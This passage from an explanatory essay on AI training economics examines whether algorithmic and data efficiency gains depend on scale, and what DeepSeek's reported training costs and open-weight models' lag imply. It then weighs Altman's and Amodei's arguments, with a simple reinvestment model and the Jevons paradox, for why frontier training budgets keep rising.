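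Optimizers show the opposite pattern. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of them on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. The best was 1.4x as efficient as AdamW, the standard choice, on the smallest models but only 1.1x as efficient on the largest. A developer that tested such an optimizer only on small models would overestimate its benefit for large ones.

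Nobody has measured how post-training gains vary with scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably works better in larger models, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it. Several studies report that small models stop improving early under this kind of training. These results suggest that the gains depend on scale, but they do not provide a compute multiplier for each scale.

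### Better data as the rival explanation

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 even though their architectures and training setups are practically identical. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

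Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written and human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers. None of this measures how much data contributed, and Millidge says he is arguing from experience. He proposed measuring this by training old and new model recipes on both old and new datasets.

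*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind, which found a larger multiplier for data than for model recipes. The two gains were largely independent, since adding a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer can therefore benefit from better data without the newest architecture.

This result is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. The experiment compared only Transformer recipes, the oldest being GPT-2's, so it left out the largest scale-dependent change, the switch to Transformers. It also stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where other scale-dependent gains would still be small.

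The two explanations also concern different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text. Training on synthetic mathematics problems may do little to improve that prediction, but it can greatly raise a model's score on a mathematics test. One of the paper's coauthors made a similar point in an online discussion of Millidge's essay, *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and added that the paper does not claim better data accounts for the progress its estimates leave unexplained.

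Data is a better explanation than scale dependence for the efficiency gains of recent years. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers cannot explain why gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-3, because both are Transformers trained with the same compute. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year before its February 2026 survey, even though training compute grew little. Scale dependence is more convincing for the longer record, which begins before the Transformer and covers a period when compute grew enormously.

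The benefit of better data can depend on scale too. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a sample of about 670 million tokens (fragments of text) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models on the whole sample and on what was left after each of five standard filters, the strictest keeping about 2%. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the whole sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the whole sample.

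Larger models could even learn from damaged text. In most of the tests, a 330-million-parameter model reached a lower loss when the researchers added documents whose words they had shuffled. A shuffled sentence about France and Paris still shows that the two words occur together.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text from a collection of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute, so filtering should still help in the largest current runs, though probably less than in small ones. The result concerns only the removal of web pages, so it does not show that data written by experts or generated by stronger models loses value at scale.

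### What a small budget can gain

If most progress depends on scale, a small developer gets less from each published innovation and would struggle to discover the important ones. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer had an advantage of only about 6x, and Chinchilla rebalancing had almost no advantage in runs of the size Kaplan and colleagues tested. Byrnes suggests that the Kaplan error lasted two years partly because it mattered little until runs became very large, and partly because finding it took many expensive training runs. Large developers pay for such tests, and others can then adopt whatever they publish.

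A steeper line also makes additional spending more worthwhile. By the first version's figures, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer. Such an innovation makes a given level of ability cheaper to reach, but it also gives companies a reason to spend more.

If most progress comes from data, the outlook for small developers is better, because good filtered datasets are public and help small models most. Byrnes's example is nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He guesses that better data accounts for 8x, cheaper hardware for 6x, better learning algorithms for 5x and software tuned to the hardware for 2.5x. Whatever the exact split, the total shows that costs can fall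 a long way without a large run.

Mertens and colleagues also found that better techniques matter most below the frontier, where they let developers build much smaller models that perform as well as older large ones. Going further may still require a large budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Synthetic data often comes from a stronger, more expensive model. Public datasets mostly draw on the same web pages, so better filtering cannot keep producing gains indefinitely.

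### Why larger runs also depend on efficiency

Developers, in turn, need efficiency gains to keep scaling up for long. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) starts from the power law for loss, under which returns to compute diminish steeply. With κ = 0.063, the value in Lu's illustration, cutting the reducible loss by 10% takes 5.3 times as much compute, and halving it takes about 60,000 times as much. The energy required is the compute divided by the compute obtained per unit of energy, so unless efficiency rises, energy use grows just as fast as compute.

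Lu then considers a developer with a constant supply of energy each year, whose efficiency doubles r times a year. After t years, its accumulated compute, as a multiple of the starting amount, is

**C(t) / C(0) = 1 + (2^(rt) − 1) / (r × ln 2)**

If efficiency doesn't improve, the developer has 11 times its starting compute after ten years, and its reducible loss has fallen by 14%. If efficiency doubles every two years, the loss falls by 25%. If it doubles every 16 months, the rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, the loss falls by 31%.

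This argument is theoretical, and "requires" is a little too strong, because a developer can also spend more, though the cost soon becomes enormous. In the earlier example, a leading developer needed $1.2 billion to reach 245 times today's effective compute after two years. With today's methods and chip prices, the same effective compute would cost $24.5 billion.

Lu also keeps κ fixed, which assumes that each efficiency gain saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. An innovation that raises κ also reduces the extra compute needed for each further improvement. With κ at about 0.09, roughly the value for the Transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, cutting reducible loss by 10% takes 3.2 times as much compute instead of 5.3 times.

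## What DeepSeek and other low-cost models show

The best-known evidence for cheap training comes from DeepSeek, which released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, a month later. DeepSeek reported training costs of about $5.6 million for V3 and, in a later paper, $294,000 for R1. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% after R1 came out. The figures suggested that a company could match the best models for far less than the leading American companies were spending. Whether those companies were wasting money depends on what the figures cover and on whether DeepSeek could have built such models before anyone else had.

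### How DeepSeek calculated its figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates training cost by multiplying the hours that chips spent on training by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a weaker version of Nvidia's H100 chip. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours and lasted just under two months.

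DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost in September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the cost calculation. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, for about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and producing examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours.

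| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. For the amount of text DeepSeek reported, pretraining would therefore take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to estimate a similar 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek published the model's parameters, so anyone can confirm its size, but as Amodei notes,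 outsiders can't check how much text DeepSeek used.

The omissions matter more than any error in the arithmetic. DeepSeek states that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure counts only chip rental, so it also excludes the cost of staff and of acquiring data. R1's figure excludes the cost of V3, the model DeepSeek refined to make R1, and of preparatory work on a model with 30 billion parameters. V3's $10,000 of post-training also depended on other work, since outputs from an earlier model in the R1 series helped teach V3 to reason.

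Rent is also a poor guide to the price of buying chips. At Amodei's rough figure of $1 billion for 50,000 chips of this generation, or $20,000 each, V3's cluster would have cost about $41 million to buy, over seven times the reported training cost. DeepSeek could use the chips for other work afterwards, so only part of that sum should count towards V3. But a company without chips could repeat the project for $5.6 million only if it could rent a cluster of that size at $2 per chip per hour.

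Press coverage did not always make these distinctions. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated the $294,000 as refuting Amodei's 2024 projection that a new model could one day cost $100 billion. That compares the cost of one late stage of training with the whole cost of a future frontier model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

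### Where the savings came from

Even with these omissions, V3's final run was unusually cheap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train on about the same amount of text, 11 times as many as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes the Meta model's performance as comparable to V3's or worse.

Most of the difference comes from mixture of experts. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. In V3, many layers contain a large set of small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. If the router keeps picking the same few, the others learn little and some chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias that affects only the router's choice, lowering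 it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

This design requires chips to exchange a lot of data, because the experts are on different machines. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets chips compute on one batch of text while data for another is in transit. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

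DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. It scaled the numbers in small groups to keep a few extreme values from reducing the precision of the rest. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

Two other techniques did less to reduce training costs. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict an additional token beyond the next one, which may help a model learn more from the same text. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier parts of a text, which mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

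Training V3 took about one-eleventh as many operations and chip-hours as training Llama 3.1 405B, so DeepSeek got roughly as many operations out of each chip-hour as Meta did. This suggests that the saving came from mixture of experts, while 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling mostly made up for weaker chips and a design that is hard to run efficiently.

### Amodei's arithmetic

Amodei published his essay the week after R1's release. He accepted the $6 million figure and asked how surprising it was:

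1. The cost of a given capability falls about 4x a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost three to four times less to train.
2. V3 is weaker than those models by about 2x on the scaling curve, which means that they could have matched it with half their compute.
3. Together, these make a model about 8x cheaper "totally normal".
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3 was on trend at best.

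Amodei's numbers imply a smaller expected saving than he suggests. If "a few" means two to five, V3 was between 3.6 and 9 times cheaper to train than Sonnet. He describes V3 as close to US models 7 to 10 months older, and over that period a cost decline of 4x a year amounts to only 2.2x to 3.2x. Doubling this to account for V3's weaker performance gives an expected saving of 4.5x to 6.3x. V3 could therefore have been somewhat ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it, but his main claim, that it was no great outlier, still holds.

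The factor of two is harder to defend because it is Amodei's judgement, not a measurement. DeepSeek's published comparison shows V3 well ahead of an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the MATH-500 mathematics test (90.2% against 78.3%). It also shows V3 behind on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (59.1% against 65.0%), and on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems (42.0% against 50.8%). If the models were equally good overall, the expected saving would be only 2.2x to 3.2x, and V3 would be ahead of trend.

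Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B exaggerates how fast the field was moving, because Meta had chosen a less efficient design and developers differ widely in efficiency at any one time. The comparison shows an 11-fold saving in five months, far more than the 1.8-fold saving expected at Amodei's rate.

Amodei also cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H800), worth about $1 billion. He guesses that the major US companies had only two to three times as many. If the reports are right, V3's final training run used about 4% of those chips for less than two months, and most of the company's computing went to other work.

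Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because he runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter US controls on chip exports to China. His case for controls would look weaker if a few thousand inferior chips were enough to reach the frontier. But DeepSeek's chief executive agreed that chips are important. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that the company's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. The paper concludes that even very effective controls could not completely stop progress in the countries they target, which is compatible with Amodei's view that they would slow it.

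His explanation of R1 has held up well. He guessed that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", eight months before DeepSeek published the $294,000 figure. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and that companies had spent so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected this opportunity to disappear quickly as the leaders raised their spending on it to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

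### What later models cost

Other developers soon reported similar costs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collects the chip-hours that developers have disclosed. The table below prices them all at $2 an hour, although the chips differ. The row for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an estimate based on the 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens given in the *Kimi K2* (2025) technical report. It assumes that Moonshot used its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did.

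| Model | Parameters used per token | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 30.8 million | $62 million |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss public institutions) | 70 billion | about 6 million | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 32 billion | 2.4 million (estimate) | $4.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 billion | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |

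OpenAI's place at the bottom of the table supports Amodei's prediction that American companies would reach the same costs. A company can train a cheap model and very expensive ones in the same year. Reinforcement learning costs were also rising by then. MiniMax spent $530,000 on that stage alone for its M1 model, nearly twice R1's entire $294,000 cost.

The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are much larger. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2 had a year earlier. A summary of the technical report lists a 2.5x gain in pretraining efficiency over K2. Moonshot measured this gain itself, over about a year, and it falls within the 2x to 4x range that the broader evidence supports for pretraining. The number of parameters therefore grew by more than pretraining efficiency did.

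Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. At DeepSeek's efficiency and rental price, pretraining such a model would cost about $535,000 per trillion tokens, or $8 million for 15 trillion tokens and $16 million for 30 trillion. Reinforcement learning, experiments and staff would add to that cost. A similar estimate for Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would require knowing how many parameters it uses per token and how much text Moonshot trained it on.

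### How far open-weight models trail

Most of the low-cost models are open-weight, so their lag behind the best closed models gives a rough idea of how quickly followers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

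The lag depends on when you measure it, because it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and R1 was 130. These figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI found similar average lags with its index, about three months in October 2025 and four months in its May 2026 analysis.

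The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, reported that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute used its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

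*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Because developers can tune models to public tests, the shorter lags probably understate how far behind open-weight models are. Every estimate also starts from the date a closed model was released, but as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

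A short lag does not by itself show that catching up is cheap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. R1 trailed o1 by 130 days. In that time, algorithmic progress of 3x a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5, and progress of 10x a year would cut it by a factor of 2.3. Unless the guess about o1 is badly wrong, the remaining factor of four to seven came from DeepSeek's own ingenuity, what it learned from others, or inefficiency at OpenAI.

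### Reaching the frontier or copying it

Knowing that a goal is achievable helps later developers reach it, even without access to others' secrets. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with far less training compute. Ho gives a similar example from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

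However, DeepSeek described its techniques in enough detail for richer competitors to adopt them, and savings that both sides share do not narrow the gap between them. Copying has not removed the need for research either, as MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs. Even a follower that knew exactly what to do on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

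Distillation from a leader's model gives followers a more one-sided advantage. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique by fine-tuning six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 training examples from its own models, mostly R1. The table compares three of the fine-tuned Alibaba models with R1.

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
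| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but it lost more than half on the other two tests. Distillation therefore saves a great deal of compute for some narrow skills and much less for broad ability. Ho admits that his examples for broad ability are weak. One is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after training on one-sixth as much text, though distillation was only part of how it was trained. He guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

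Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Amodei took no position on such reports in his essay. The number of active parameters accounts for the large gap between V3's cost and Llama's, whether or not the reports are true. Leading developers could cut off this source of data by keeping their best models private or restricting them to chosen customers.

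Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that developers behind the frontier are not just copying the leaders. It ranks Moonshot's K3 close behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Moonshot has far fewer resources, and maintains that distillation from American models contributed little at most. It attributes Moonshot's success to using widely known methods well in data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. Ho grants that scarce compute may also push researchers towards riskier ideas that save a lot of it, since a failed experiment costs less in a small run.

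K3 is strong evidence that followers do more than imitate outputs, but weaker evidence that they could lead, because the methods that Moonshot executed so well came largely from elsewhere. As Ho notes, modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had the most compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds the same order in benchmark scores, with open models reaching each level later. Llama 2 scored 40 on its composite scale when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. Open models passed 76 only with Llama 3.1 405B, by which time GPT-4o scored higher. V3 then matched GPT-4o in December 2024.

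Followers have shown that a company can reach a recent frontier for much less than the leaders spend, partly through real gains in efficiency, but not that anyone can get there first on a small budget. Ho thinks a tenfold disadvantage in compute is probably too large for efficiency to overcome, but does not rule out a breakthrough. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, yet its best open-weight model is about three months further behind, which suggests that money alone is not enough.

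Kimi K3.1 Pro has come closest to breaking this pattern. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index when it launched in October 2026, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 (all 53). By early December, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led it 368 to 337 on the separate index that Raschka uses.

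## Why Altman and Amodei expect spending to rise

Altman and Amodei expect companies to spend more even as training gets cheaper, because they think a more capable model is worth far more than the extra money it takes to build. Whether cheaper training leads to larger budgets therefore depends mainly on how much more valuable AI becomes as it gets more capable, which is much harder to measure than the cost of computing.

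### Altman's case

In May 2024, Altman told students at Stanford University that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, "as long as we can figure out a way to pay the bills" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*). In this remark, his best known on the subject, Altman was stating his priorities more than making an argument.

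He gave his reasons in February 2025 in a short essay, *Three Observations*. By AGI he means, loosely, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. His three observations are:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and lower prices lead to much more use.
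3. The value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is "super-exponential".

He concludes from the third that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

Taken alone, the first observation is a reason to stop scaling up. Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so a company that has trained a $1 billion model would have to spend $10 billion on the next step and $100 billion on the one after. If each step brings in $20 billion, the first is worth buying but the second loses $80 billion. If the second brings in $200 billion instead, both are worth buying. "Super-exponential" means that value grows by a larger factor at every step, so it eventually outgrows the tenfold rise in cost.

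Altman illustrates this growth with an example but doesn't measure it. He asks readers to imagine a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, and then to imagine a million of them in every field of knowledge work. The example makes it plausible that value jumps when a model becomes good enough to do a whole job, but it doesn't show whether the next improvement would bring a larger or smaller jump.

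Since then Altman has talked less about training and more about serving customers. In September 2025 he wrote that 10 gigawatts of computing might find a cure for cancer or provide a tutor for every student on earth, and that nobody wants to choose between them. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* connects the post to a planned $100 billion investment by Nvidia. In March 2026 he said that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in roughly 16 months, between o1 and GPT-5.4, according to the transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. OpenAI was still short of computing, and he wanted to "flood the market" because he thought a shortage would raise prices and leave AI mostly to the rich.

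He also expects some customers to eventually spend billions of dollars on single problems. OpenAI has begun doing this itself, on a smaller scale. In an October 2026 interview, Altman said the company had used about $10 million of computing on one proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of millions of dollars on mathematics research altogether. Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese edition of the interview, adds that he would rather have a trillion AIs slightly above human level than one far above it. This kind of demand is hard to satisfy because there is always a harder problem or another agent to run. But a $10 million proof that earns nothing adds to the demand for computing without bringing in revenue to pay for it.

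Altman has also changed his view of the financial risk. Early in 2025, OpenAI feared that revenue would not keep up with the computing it was buying, so it branched out into consumer apps and media, partly to make use of the chips. According to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman thought that fear absurd by July 2026 because revenue across the industry had grown faster than anyone expected. He argued that a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training even if rivals copied OpenAI's models through distillation. In *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*, Podcast Alpha (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "badly undershot" because he "got psyched out by the financial markets".

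### Amodei's case

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that companies put every saving back into training, "limited only by the company's financial resources". He claimed both that they get smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend", which would keep spending flat, and that spending keeps rising until someone builds AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. In a ChinaTalk interview that year, he said that the push to spend more on better models had "outstripped" the trend towards cheaper ones.

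Amodei makes the stronger claim because he thinks small differences on the scaling curve matter a great deal in practice. He suggests that another tenfold increase in training cost may be the difference between a model with an undergraduate's skill and one with a PhD's. Like Altman's view of agents, this is a judgement about value, and Amodei gives no figures for what customers would pay for each model.

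A year later, in a February 2026 interview, Amodei argued for limits on spending. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing if it expected what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei replied that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order computing based on that forecast. But if it committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, it could not avoid bankruptcy.

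This can happen even if the forecast isn't far off. At fivefold annual growth instead of tenfold, $10 billion becomes $250 billion after two years, a quarter of the $1 trillion bill. Amodei was fairly confident that the technology would arrive on time but much less sure how quickly businesses would pay for it. He therefore favoured commitments in the hundreds of billions rather than the trillions, and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve every customer if demand grew faster. He had called this a "real dilemma" in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025).

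Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that this figure would triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion or more annually. He argued that a company could be right about the direction of this growth and still go bankrupt if it misjudged the timing.

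His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described the company's approach in January 2026 as "do more with less", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals*. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Getting more from each dollar than its rivals do can make it worthwhile for a company to spend more.

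### A small model of reinvestment

A simple model shows when that happens. Suppose a company spends S dollars on training, and each dollar buys A units of effective compute. A reflects both better methods and cheaper chips, so it equals A(t) / p(t) in the cost identity. The company gets AS units of effective compute, and its profit is the value of that compute minus S. It should keep spending until the last dollar adds one dollar of value.

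Suppose first that value is v × log(AS), using the natural logarithm, where v is a constant. An extra dollar of spending then adds v / S dollars of value, which equals one when S = v, so the best budget is v, whatever A is. A fourfold gain in efficiency adds about 1.4v to the model's value at every level of spending, so the company has no reason to change its budget.

Now suppose that value is v × (AS)^β, with β between 0 and 1. Returns still diminish, but more slowly. Setting the value of the last dollar to one gives

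**S = (βv)^(1/(1−β)) × A^(β/(1−β))**

so the best budget rises with efficiency. If the company only wants to reach one fixed level of effective compute, E, it pays E / A and its costs fall.

| What the company values | Best spending | Effect of a 4x efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed level E | E / A | Falls to a quarter |
| v × log(AS) | v | No change |
| v × (AS)^0.2 | Grows as A^0.25 | Rises 1.4x |
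| v × (AS)^0.5 | Grows as A | Rises 4x |
| v × (AS)^0.8 | Grows as A^4 | Rises 256x |

Altman's logarithmic law relates resources only to intelligence, so which row applies depends on how intelligence turns into value. If every step of intelligence adds the same amount of value, the logarithmic row applies and budgets stay flat. If every step multiplies value by the same factor, value is a power of effective compute, as in the last three rows. If that factor keeps growing, as "super-exponential" implies, there is no best budget, because past some point each extra dollar returns more than a dollar. The company should then spend everything it can raise. Amodei described this situation when he wrote that only a company's funds limit its training.

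His comparison of an undergraduate with a PhD shows how much the best budget depends on β. Suppose that a tenfold increase in effective compute produces that improvement. If customers would pay twice as much for the better model, β is 0.30, and a fourfold efficiency gain multiplies the best budget by 1.8. If they would pay five times as much, β is 0.70 and the same gain multiplies it by 25. At ten times as much, β reaches 1 and the best budget has no upper limit. Few employers pay a PhD five times what they pay a graduate, which suggests that β is low. But a model that can finish a job without supervision may be worth many times more than one that almost can.

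Past spending gives only a loose check on β. If methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier examples, A grows about 4.5x a year, while the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5x a year. If efficiency alone had driven that cost growth, β would be about 0.46. But ChatGPT's success and investors' enthusiasm, among other things, also raised budgets over the same years, so β could be much lower.

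People often talk about AGI as a fixed target. If reaching it took a $100 billion training run today, it would take only about $5 billion in two years at the same rates, so a company in no hurry would wait. Spending on a fixed target can still rise for a while, since companies that have not reached it may try larger runs each year, but cheaper training lowers the cost of getting there. Altman avoids this objection because he expects AI to keep becoming more valuable beyond AGI. The objection applies more to Amodei's 2025 essay, in which spending rises until AI reaches a particular level.

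By February 2026 Amodei was describing something close to the logarithmic row. He told Patel that a company might devote half its computing to training. Raising that to 70% would provide only 1.4 times as much training compute, and with logarithmic returns the extra money would be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Training would settle at a substantial share of the business, "not 5%, not 95%". In the model, this makes v proportional to revenue. A better AI model is worth more to a company with more customers, so the training budget grows in step with the business. Efficiency matters only indirectly, to the extent that better and cheaper AI models bring in more customers.

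This version of the argument is easier to defend than the 2025 version because it requires only that revenue keep growing, not that value grow faster than exponentially with intelligence. Altman's remark about a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue rests on much the same idea.

Amodei also explained why a company that follows this rule can lose money for years. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. That same year, however, the company spends $10 billion training its successor and loses $7 billion overall. Each new model can pay for itself if it finds a large enough market, but the $10 billion model has yet to earn anything, so the losses alone don't show whether the spending is wise.

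### The Jevons paradox

After DeepSeek's models came out, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others compared AI to coal. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. More efficient engines need less coal for the same work, but people may want so much more work done that they burn more coal overall.

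The reinvestment model has the same structure. Effective compute corresponds to the work, and a gain in efficiency lowers its price. If customers buy over 1% more when the price falls 1%, total spending rises. In the power-law rows of the table, they buy 1 / (1 − β) percent more, which is always over 1%. In the logarithmic row, they buy exactly 1% more, so a company gets four times the effective compute for the same money. If the gain came from better methods, the company uses no more chips than before.

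In an early 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Barnett points out that most studies of modern energy use find the rebound too small to cancel the saving. More efficient cars, for example, have tended to lower fuel costs without raising total fuel use. More efficient use of water, however, has often raised total water use. So he thinks the coal analogy is a poor argument when applied to AI, although he agrees with its conclusion.

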